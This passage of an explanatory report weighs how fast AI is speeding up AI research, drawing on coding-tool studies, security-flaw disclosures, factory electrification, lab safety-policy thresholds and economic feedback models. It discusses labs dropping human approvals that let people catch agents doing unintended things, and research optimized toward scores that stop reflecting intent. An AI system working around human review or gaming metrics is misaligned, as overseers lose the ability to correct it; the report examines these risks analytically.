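There was more than 17 times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases. The delay moved to the work between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding when a program is ready.

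Demirer and colleagues use a formula to describe how a gain at one stage passes to the next. If output at one stage rises by a factor of A and people put the same effort into the next stage, output there rises by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much the next stage depends on the output of the previous one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. The gain shrinks further over the next four stages, to 9% for releases. Autocomplete's 228% increase in code already produces almost all of that 9%, so in this model, writing code even faster would barely increase releases further.

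Supervised agents raised releases by about 20%, twice the maximum the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' help with later stages, such as summarizing changes for reviewers. They conclude that the gap between code and releases could narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

The low σ is only suggestive evidence of how software production works in general. Demirer and colleagues assumed the same two values at every stage and did not let developers move their time from coding to review. Real developers can do that, and the task model gives a higher ceiling when people move to the remaining work.

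The estimates in the table also have weaknesses. The autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the last column adds up effects on different people. Each developer's percentage change counts equally, which gives heavy weight to occasional programmers. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, so total output rose by less than the average percentage change. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other was followed by a 23% increase in commits, far below the 109% for supervised agents.

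The figure for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, or 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but barely changed among users of two other agents. Releases also take time to prepare, and 30 weeks may be too short for developers to reorganize their work, since factory owners took decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors. Most importantly, a count of releases doesn't measure how good they are. A developer could use AI to put three times as many improvements into each version without releasing versions more often.

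Data from app stores help a little with this last problem, because they include a rough measure of use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But the total use of newly released apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores where Demirer and colleagues tracked it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people had no more time to find and try them. If the second explanation is right, the final bottleneck was customers' attention, which has no close equivalent inside an AI laboratory.

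*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a much smaller effect on coding itself. It analyzed more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that online code contributions rose by 3.6%. The studies measure different things, because Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who had adopted particular tools.

### Finding security flaws

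In computer security, speeding up one stage appears to have sped up much of the process. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked public records of discoveries for a change of pace around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, rose sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Disclosures rose from nine to 36 by late June for the data-transfer program cURL, and from 210 to 342 by early August for the Firefox browser.

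Microsoft's count is especially informative because the company lists a vulnerability once it has fixed it. By 11 August it had listed 1,927, which is about 2.5 times the 2025 rate on a yearly basis. If repairs had been a firm bottleneck, Microsoft would have accumulated many unfixed vulnerabilities and the count would have risen much less.

Finding security vulnerabilities used to take scarce expertise, and AI is unusually good at it. Checking the result can be quick, because an attack that works in a test proves that the flaw exists. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a working attack by morning. The automated stage seems to have been the main bottleneck here, and the later stages had spare capacity.

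AI's part in the increase is clearer for some programs than for others. Reports credit AI with finding at least 15 of cURL's 36 flaws and 18 of OpenSSL's 39, but only 11% of Firefox's and 1.3% of Microsoft's. Many discoverers may not mention using AI, and fear of AI-assisted attacks may also have led companies to spend more on ordinary searches. In cURL, 12 of the 15 AI-credited flaws were in the lowest severity category, compared with 10 of the other 21.

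The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has also not yet risen as much as the number discovered. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Many of the new discoveries may be unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which would be a success. It is too early to tell, because attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure.

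### Mathematics and algorithms

METR found a probable but smaller acceleration in mathematics. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, about twice as many as in January, though the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. Counting solutions to problems that mathematicians had already listed as important is a stricter test. AI helped to solve three of these in 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, though one of the three was only half of a problem. Such lists are short, and mathematicians had been solving just under two of Ben Green's 100 open problems a year, so a few extra solutions could be chance.

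Work on algorithms is closer to AI research, and METR saw no clear acceleration there. It followed seven measures of progress, including measures for the chess program Stockfish, file compression and software for solving scheduling problems. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

One of the seven is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since 2019, researchers have cut the training time about 700-fold. By August 2026, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the gain. Progress sped up in September 2025, possibly because contestants used AI without saying so. AI also set the latest official record in a similar competition for image recognition,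 cutting the time by about 23%, which is not unusually large by past standards.

METR calls this something of a puzzle, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. Perhaps people spent much more money searching for vulnerabilities, or AI is better at that task. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. METR's data are also rough, because AI agents collected and analyzed them and some series had only a few entries.

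### How far the cases apply to AI research

AI research resembles software development more than drug discovery. A new training method doesn't need years of trials in patients, and agents can take part in every step from the code to the analysis. AI agents have already moved from writing lines of code to preparing whole pull requests, whereas screening robots could never go on to run clinical trials. Bottlenecks may therefore be less permanent in AI research than in the earlier cases.

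The drug industry's problem with poor tests could still recur in AI research. A laboratory uses small models to decide what to try on large ones, much as a drug company uses mice to decide what to try on people. If small experiments predict poorly, improving them moderately could help more than agents that propose a hundred times as many ideas. AI companies have a stronger incentive than drug companies to improve their experiments. Scannell notes that when a new disease model leads to a successful treatment, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the model, so companies invest too little in such models. An AI company can keep its methods secret if it finds a better way to predict large training runs.

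Being digital also does not guarantee a speedup. The nanoGPT competition has an automatic score and no physical experiments, yet its record shows no obvious jump. It is a better comparison for AI research than drug discovery is, but still a narrow one. Its contestants improve a program that others have already made hundreds of times faster, while a large company can also work on new data, new training environments and new kinds of model.

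These cases can't be used to estimate how much automation would speed up AI research. They are a few well-known examples, not a representative sample of all research, and in most of them nobody can observe what would have happened without automation. They do give a reason to check whether the automated stage was limiting the others. In the search for security flaws, it apparently was, because the later stages could handle many more discoveries. In drug discovery, the automated stage was not the limit, and companies took more candidates into human trials without a good way to tell which would work. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in such trials, chosen using laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

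## Reorganizing research around the slow steps

American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not rise much until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David thought this delay could help explain why computers had raised productivity so little by the late 1980s. According to David (1990), electric motors drove only about 5% of factory machinery around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. For much of that time, owners put the new motors into factories laid out for steam. Amdahl's law fits such a factory well because it assumes that a process keeps the same steps in the same proportions after one of them speeds up, but a laboratory with automated researchers could change its steps.

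### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change through reports by engineers who took part in it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and the whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. The first owners to buy large electric motors usually just replaced the steam engine with them. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts.

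Many factories then switched to shorter shafts, each with its own motor, so that workers could turn off a group of machines they did not need. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. In 1901, manufacturers reported that output had risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were enthusiastic early adopters, so the typical gain may have been smaller. By comparison, even free fuel would have saved no more than about 3% of costs.

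The national figures also show a late surge. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than labor and capital for about three decades, then more than 5% a year faster from 1919 to 1929. Electricity and changes in the labor market both contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. The growth of the 1920s therefore overstates what the new layouts achieved by themselves.

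### What took forty years

Replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable, so a new layout often had to wait for a new building. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which had pulleys for belts and nowhere to mount a motor. In 1904 one engineer called for a complete redesign, but a 1928 textbook described only a trend in that direction. Motors for individual machines together needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor for the whole group, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load. Many small manufacturers could not get electricity until the utilities expanded.

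Owners also had to learn how to use the motors. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which slowly produced architects and engineers who knew how to do it. The Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and installed them for free, partly because the gains did not come automatically.

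An AI laboratory could avoid some of these delays. Much of its workflow is software, which it can change without constructing a new building. It can also add a lesson one agent learns to every other agent's instructions, whereas factory architects each had to gain experience individually. Davidson's idea that AI researchers could reorganize quickly is therefore plausible, though they would still have to learn which arrangements worked, as the factory engineers did.

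### How much a new arrangement could gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on type A work, such as coding and analysis, and 50 on type B work, such as deciding which approach is most promising. If AI makes A ten times faster and the project still needs the same amount of both, it takes 5 days of A and 50 of B, for an overall speedup of about 1.8 times.

But extra A may replace some of B. Instead of thinking about which of several approaches will work, the team could build quick versions of all of them and compare the results. Suppose that, at the old pace, three days of A achieve as much as one day of B. Replacing all of B with A would then have turned a 100-day project into a 200-day one. With A ten times faster, those 200 days take 20, and the speedup over the original project is 5.

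The table shows the speedup for different amounts of replacement.

| Days of A, at the old pace, to replace one day of B | No B replaced | Half replaced | 80% replaced | All replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Replacing B with more of A saves time only if each day of B takes fewer than ten days of A to replace. It also helps less if part of B can't be replaced. With three days of A for each day of B, keeping a fifth of B lowers the speedup from 5 to 3.7. Ten days of B remain, so the speedup could not exceed 10 even if A took no time.

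The exchange rate will probably get worse as the team replaces more of B, because the tenth quick test of an approach usually adds less than the first. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can represent this. If A and B are equally important and σ is 2, the best plan puts 91% of the effort into A and gives a speedup of 5.5. If σ is 0.61, as in Tadepalli's model, the best plan puts 29% into A and gives a speedup of 2.5. Whenever σ is below 1, people should move to the slow work, as they did in the task model. The case for redesign rests partly on the claim that new methods would raise σ by letting fast work do more of what used to require slow work.

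Kwa works out a similar case for coding. If coding took half a researcher's time before AI, and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight, the labor uplift is 2.83 with a σ of 1. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

People change their mix of work when AI makes part of it easier. METR (2026) ran into this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Staff at Anthropic also build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup that they would otherwise have skipped. This is good evidence that people shift effort towards work that AI makes easier, but not that this work replaces the work that AI has not made easier.

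### Getting more from each experiment

Automated researchers would still have to wait for training runs, but they could make better use of each one.

They could stop bad runs early. Suppose a team has 16 ideas, and a full test of each takes one machine 16 days, or 256 machine-days in all. If the team drops the worse half after two days, halves the number again after four and eight days, and finishes only two tests, it uses 80 machine-days. The team still waits 16 days for the final answer, but it can test about three times as many ideas on the same machines. It risks dropping a good idea that starts slowly, as with the optimizers that changed rank during training.

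A team can also test several changes in one run. Measuring seven changes separately, with four runs of each and four of the unmodified model, takes 32 runs. A factorial design can do it in eight, each combining a different set of changes so that every change is present in four runs and absent from the other four. Comparing those two groups measures each change as precisely as the 32 separate runs would.

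This works only if the effects of the changes are additive. If two changes interact, the team may mistake their interaction for the effect of a third. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to language models do interact. A single change that made training collapse would also ruin half of the eight runs. Agents can plan such experiments and separate the effects, but they would still need extra runs to check for interactions.

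Smaller experiments could save much more compute, provided they predict full-scale results. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for either ten full-sized tests or 1,000 tests a hundredth of the size. If the benefits of the ideas follow a bell curve and the full-sized tests are perfectly accurate, the best of ten ideas will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. By the formula used earlier for drug discovery, the winner of the 1,000 small tests will on average beat that only if the correlation between small-scale scores and full-scale benefits is above about 0.47. At a correlation of 0.3, the winner will on average be 1.0 standard deviation better than a typical idea, and at 0.6 it will be 1.9 better. In practice a laboratory would use small tests to choose candidates for larger ones, but it would still need to know how well the small tests predict full-scale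 benefits.

More thought can also make some experiments unnecessary, as a memory calculation might have done for multi-query attention. Davidson's research note for Forethought gives an extreme example, credited to Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers simulate experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this is not feasible. AI researchers also think on chips, and reasoning through each multiplication would take far more computation than running the experiment. The example shows that thought can replace experiments in principle, but its usefulness to a laboratory depends on how much thought is needed.

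### Fewer approvals and easier checks

An approval can take a person ten minutes and still delay a project by a day if they are asleep or busy. The delay matters more as the agents get faster. Suppose an approval delays each project by a day and catches a mistake in one project out of ten. If an uncaught mistake wastes 20 days, dropping the approval saves one day per project but loses an average of two to mistakes. If a mistake wastes only five days, the average loss is half a day, so dropping the approval saves half a day overall.

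A laboratory could use this calculation to decide which approvals to keep, but the calculation counts only the laboratory's own time. Approvals also give people a chance to notice when an agent is doing something they did not intend, and missing this could harm people outside the laboratory. A laboratory under pressure to move quickly could easily drop too many approvals, especially if serious mistakes are rare.

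AI can do some of the checking instead. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now looks for bugs and security flaws in each proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so this is good evidence for adding AI review to human review. It is much weaker evidence for replacing human review, because it does not show whether the AI would have missed many of the bugs that engineers caught.

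A laboratory could also choose research directions whose results are easier to check. Factories made a similar adjustment when they switched to specialized machines that did one job at nearly constant speed. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary, and the specialized machines made this less of a problem. Devine could not tell whether the cheap motors helped cause the switch or merely benefited from it.

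In AI research, this could mean spending less on vague questions about how models behave and more on making training faster, which a program can measure. Agents could then work for days without waiting for a person's opinion. But the laboratory risks neglecting important problems, including some safety problems, because they are hard to score. It might also become very good at raising scores that no longer reflect what it wants. Factories had an advantage because customers would soon stop buying a machine-made part that did not fit.

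### What laboratories had changed by 2026

The best public evidence of reorganization is about how work is divided between people and agents. Anthropic describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. OpenAI has also reallocated research compute, increasing the share used for coding agents a hundredfold. Both companies have mostly moved people from doing the work to directing and reviewing it, as the task model predicts for complements.

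There is less evidence of agents organizing research among themselves. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, agents worked in parallel and shared their findings as they went. Anthropic does not compare them with agents that worked alone, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped. The problem also had a clear score, so each agent could easily see which of the others' ideas were worth copying. Coordination would be harder on a question where agents disagreed about what counted as progress.

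These arrangements may not work for a much larger workforce. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that within a year or two the leading laboratories' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If 200,000 agents each asked for one ten-minute decision a day, each member of a 4,000-person staff would spend more than eight hours a day answering them. The agents would have to settle most questions among themselves or wait.

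Shared infrastructure can become a bottleneck too. The Next Web reports that GitHub handled about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and that the company was struggling to add capacity fast enough. A laboratory that removes one delay may soon have to rebuild systems that used to have spare capacity.

Reorganization has also changed how Anthropic's staff work with one another. One employee said that asking Claude for help had replaced small favors between colleagues, and that each request was a lost chance to work with someone. Another said that when everything broke, they realized they had lost track of what they were doing. These are only two people, but informal conversations are one way researchers discover mistakes and duplicated work. If agents take over these favors, the laboratory may need a new way to share that knowledge.

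### Testing a new way of working

A laboratory can quickly measure some effects of a new workflow, such as how long code waits for review or how often runs crash. Finding out whether the workflow leads to better research takes much longer. If a typical project takes 37 days, as in the fastest version of the earlier 100-day example, even one comparison between two workflows takes more than a month. Projects differ so much that the laboratory would need many of them to detect a modest improvement. It could run them in parallel, but they would compete for the same chips.

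Someone also has to recognize when a new workflow is failing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not change course after their research approaches failed, so they would be poor judges of when to abandon a plan for the whole laboratory. People could decide instead, but the redesign would then use the scarce attention it was meant to save. Better agents might remove this problem. Until then, a laboratory could cut most of its waiting time within weeks and still need months to learn whether its new way of choosing projects is better than the old one.

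## Proposed milestones for the start of a feedback loop

AI already helps to improve AI, so in a weak sense the feedback loop has begun. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several milestones for when the loop becomes important. Most are capability levels, which describe work that an AI can do, such as all of a company's coding. Anthropic has also set a threshold based on how fast AI is observed to be improving and why. Economists have tried to estimate the strength of the feedback, which determines whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

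### Capability levels

The best-known milestones come from AI 2027, which gives each one a multiplier estimating how much faster research would go once AI reached it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) studies what might happen after AI replaces every researcher at a company. OpenAI has also set two goals.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Assumed speedup |
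| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | Any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI 2027) | The best human researcher's job, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (AI 2027) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 |
| Full replacement (Davidson and Houlden) | Every researcher's work, with 30 AIs per person, each thinking 30 times as fast | 2–32, median 8 |
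| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a person a few days | Not in the definition |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Further progress on deep learning and on making AI safe | Not in the definition |

How much each level of AI speeds up research matters as much as the level itself. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* explains that the forecasters thought people without AI would need 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and another 19 years to get to a superintelligent one. With research going 5 times faster in the first step and 25 times faster in the second, these steps take about eight and nine months. If a superhuman AI researcher made research only 5 times faster, the second step would take almost four years. So someone who saw AI reach a level would still have to measure the speedup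 before relying on the rest of the forecast.

The forecasters did not expect every level to speed up research much. One level, which came before the superhuman coder, was an AI that could match the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They expected this AI in 2026 and thought it would make research only 1.05 to 1.6 times faster.

Under their full definition, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. But the definition doesn't count choosing and prioritizing experiments as coding, so people could still be making all of those decisions. The group's later forecasts use an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

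The researcher levels are harder to recognize. Greenblatt thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman's misreading of this milestone shows that two careful observers could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it. One of the forecasters explained that the multipliers cover the work researchers and engineers do now, and that he would treat data collection separately. A company could therefore reach a level and still lack the human data it needed to go further.

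Even "full automation" can mean very different things. Davidson and Houlden point out that a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI, which would hardly increase its research labor, or with a million much better ones. They chose 30 AIs per researcher, each working at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much labor. These AIs are only as capable as the people they replace, so Davidson and Houlden consider them closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers.

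Their range of 2 to 32 for the speedup relies heavily on opinion. In one survey they used, five AI researchers estimated how much the same 900-fold increase in labor would speed up AI progress overall. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speedup separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden double both means to get the speedup of software progress alone, because they assume that software accounts for half of recent progress. Even after this speedup, they think there is about a 40% chance that software progress would not accelerate further.

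OpenAI's goals are looser. It says it has already built the research intern. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI reports strong progress toward the automated researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. An AI could "further progress" by making one useful discovery a year or by replacing the whole staff, so the date alone gives little indication of when research would speed up. The percentage of tasks automated is a more precise measure if everyone agrees on which tasks to count. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a simple model by Kwa that forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

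Capability levels can give an earlier warning than measurements of research speed, because a company can test a new model before it has changed the pace of research.

### Observed speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the point at which automated AI research would call for much stronger safety measures. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it met if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

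- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
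- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. To achieve this in one year while its compute still grows only threefold, a company must make its algorithms 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

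Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall AI progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress, AI must multiply researchers' productivity by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so this multiplier would have to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it would need to be around ten after several months. These figures depend on how easily labor can substitute for experiments, but on any of them a company could more than double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of doubling overall progress.

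In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating what it called effective scaling. The entry-level threshold became hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

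Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and described the acceleration as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress.

The July revision dealt with a different case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace because good ideas were running out, but AI doubled it, keeping the pace the same. The overall speedup would be 2, but Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and progress would stay steady if the two effects kept canceling out. This is reasonable for predicting an explosion, but a company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress while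 remaining below the threshold.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar pair of thresholds. One was for AI that could automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The other was for AI whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Because "substantially" is less precise than a factor of two, the second threshold is easier to satisfy or dispute.

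Measuring the speed of progress tracks the outcome that matters, whatever AI can do by itself, but the result comes late. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and needs three releases to be sure of a new trend. If its speed of progress doubles, it will take a year to confirm this, and in that year it will make as much progress as it used to make in two. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces how Anthropic's description of this risk changed in its filings for a stock market listing. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

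The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, which reduces the delay but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify those models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

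### Strength of the feedback

Tadepalli's economic model can be used to estimate whether the acceleration would sustain itself. It extends the task model, in which people do the tasks that AI cannot, and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks, and how well, with a given amount of inference compute.

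Efficiency and capability each have a return, similar to the r for fully automated research. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

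If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company's workforce of AI coders grows rapidly, but the company still has to wait for people to do everything else. If only capability improves fast enough, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the AI workforce grows too slowly because the same chips have to cover a wider range of work while new ideas get harder to find.

Research can keep accelerating even if people always do some of the work, as long as the human share keeps halving quickly enough. Each halving raises the limit on how much AI can speed up research.

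Tadepalli estimates the returns from past growth rates:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g_ν, growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | One estimate of the cost of running models and three of the cost of training them |
| g_R, growth in research effort | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
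| g_h, growth in time horizons | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | METR's data since 2023 |
| s, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | An earlier study of horizons and compute |
| k, how fast longer horizons shrink the human share | 1.31 | The lengths of 96 METR tasks |
| σ, elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | Epoch AI's GATE model |

The growth rates are natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 would mean doubling every year. The value of k depends on how research time is divided between short and long tasks. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

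The efficiency return is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the capability return is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold at the central estimates, but the efficiency condition barely does. Lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth differ by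 a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than measuring all the other inputs better combined.

The capability return is less sensitive to any one assumption. Lowering σ from 0.61 to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, reduces the return from 3.45 to about 1.9. Using the slower growth of time horizons since 2019 reduces it to about 2.3, and making both changes reduces it to about 1.3. But k may be too high. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and few of them are very long, whereas a laboratory's work includes decisions that take months to judge. With k at 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, and σ at 0.3, the capability return is only about 0.8. The calculation also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon, including those that require research judgment.

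### What Tadepalli's model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. In the model, AI researchers never have to wait for a test. Suppose that labor has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and that experiment compute grew as fast as research staff in the past but stays fixed afterward. The returns to labor would be 55% of Tadepalli's estimates, or about 0.6 for efficiency and 1.9 for capability. The loop would no longer sustain itself at the central estimates. It might if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need, an effect this calculation leaves out.

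Some of the model's omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model would treat AI that chose research directions much better than any person as only an efficiency gain on that task, so it leaves out most of what forecasters expect from superhuman judgment. It is also unsuited to a world in which AI does all the research. The data come from different periods, since the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

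### Estimates of the present loop

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish capability from efficiency, but conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They focus on measuring the overall response at each step, such as how much research output rises when a company has more AI labor. Tadepalli instead derives the responses from assumptions about tasks, which makes it possible to use historical data but adds possible sources of error.

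Naam is more skeptical and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is the number of points of further improvement that each point of improvement produces, its current strength would be about 0.1 to 0.2. An initial gain of 10 points would then lead to another one or two points, then a fraction of a point, and the total would level off at 11 to 12.5.

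Naam also distinguishes autonomous self-improvement from runaway growth. His five types of self-improvement range from AI that makes researchers more productive, through three levels of increasing autonomy, to a runaway loop. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway loop unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

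These estimates conflict with Tadepalli's less than they seem to, because Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if both kinds of improvement continued at their historical returns. The loop is weaker while people still do most of the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI supplies 10% of research labor, and that human and AI labor simply add together, as they do in Tadepalli's model when AI can do enough of the tasks. Doubling AI's efficiency then increases total labor by only 10%. An efficiency return of 1.07 acts like a return of about 0.11, so the loop is about nine times too weak to sustain itself. When AI supplies 95% of the labor, the same return acts like one of about 1.02. A loop could therefore be far too weak today and still become self-sustaining later.

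### Reaching one milestone without the others

A company can reach a capability level without speeding up its research. AI could meet the level in Anthropic's policy by replacing the whole research staff at five times the cost, without doing the work any faster. A superhuman coder might also speed up research by less than AI 2027's multiplier of 5. In the 100-day project described earlier, coding takes 35 days, so even an AI that coded instantly would make the project only 1.5 times faster. The company could get a larger speedup by reorganizing its research, but reaching the capability level does not guarantee one.

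Progress can also speed up before AI reaches the higher levels. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before while human researchers remained in control. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model in November 2026, did not seem close to replacing the research staff. Many partial improvements can add up to a large one, especially when people move to the work that has not been automated.

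Neither a capability level nor a faster pace shows that the feedback sustains itself. In Tadepalli's model, once AI does nearly all the work, the growth rate of AI changes by a factor of 2^(r − 1) each time cumulative research doubles, where r is the lower of the two returns. If r is 1.07, the growth rate rises by about 5% per doubling, which would be very hard to see in benchmark scores. If r is 0.93, it falls by about 5%. A company that had just doubled its pace would look almost the same in either case while it did research that would have taken years at the old rate, although the higher r leads to an explosion and the lower r to a gradual slowdown.

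## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

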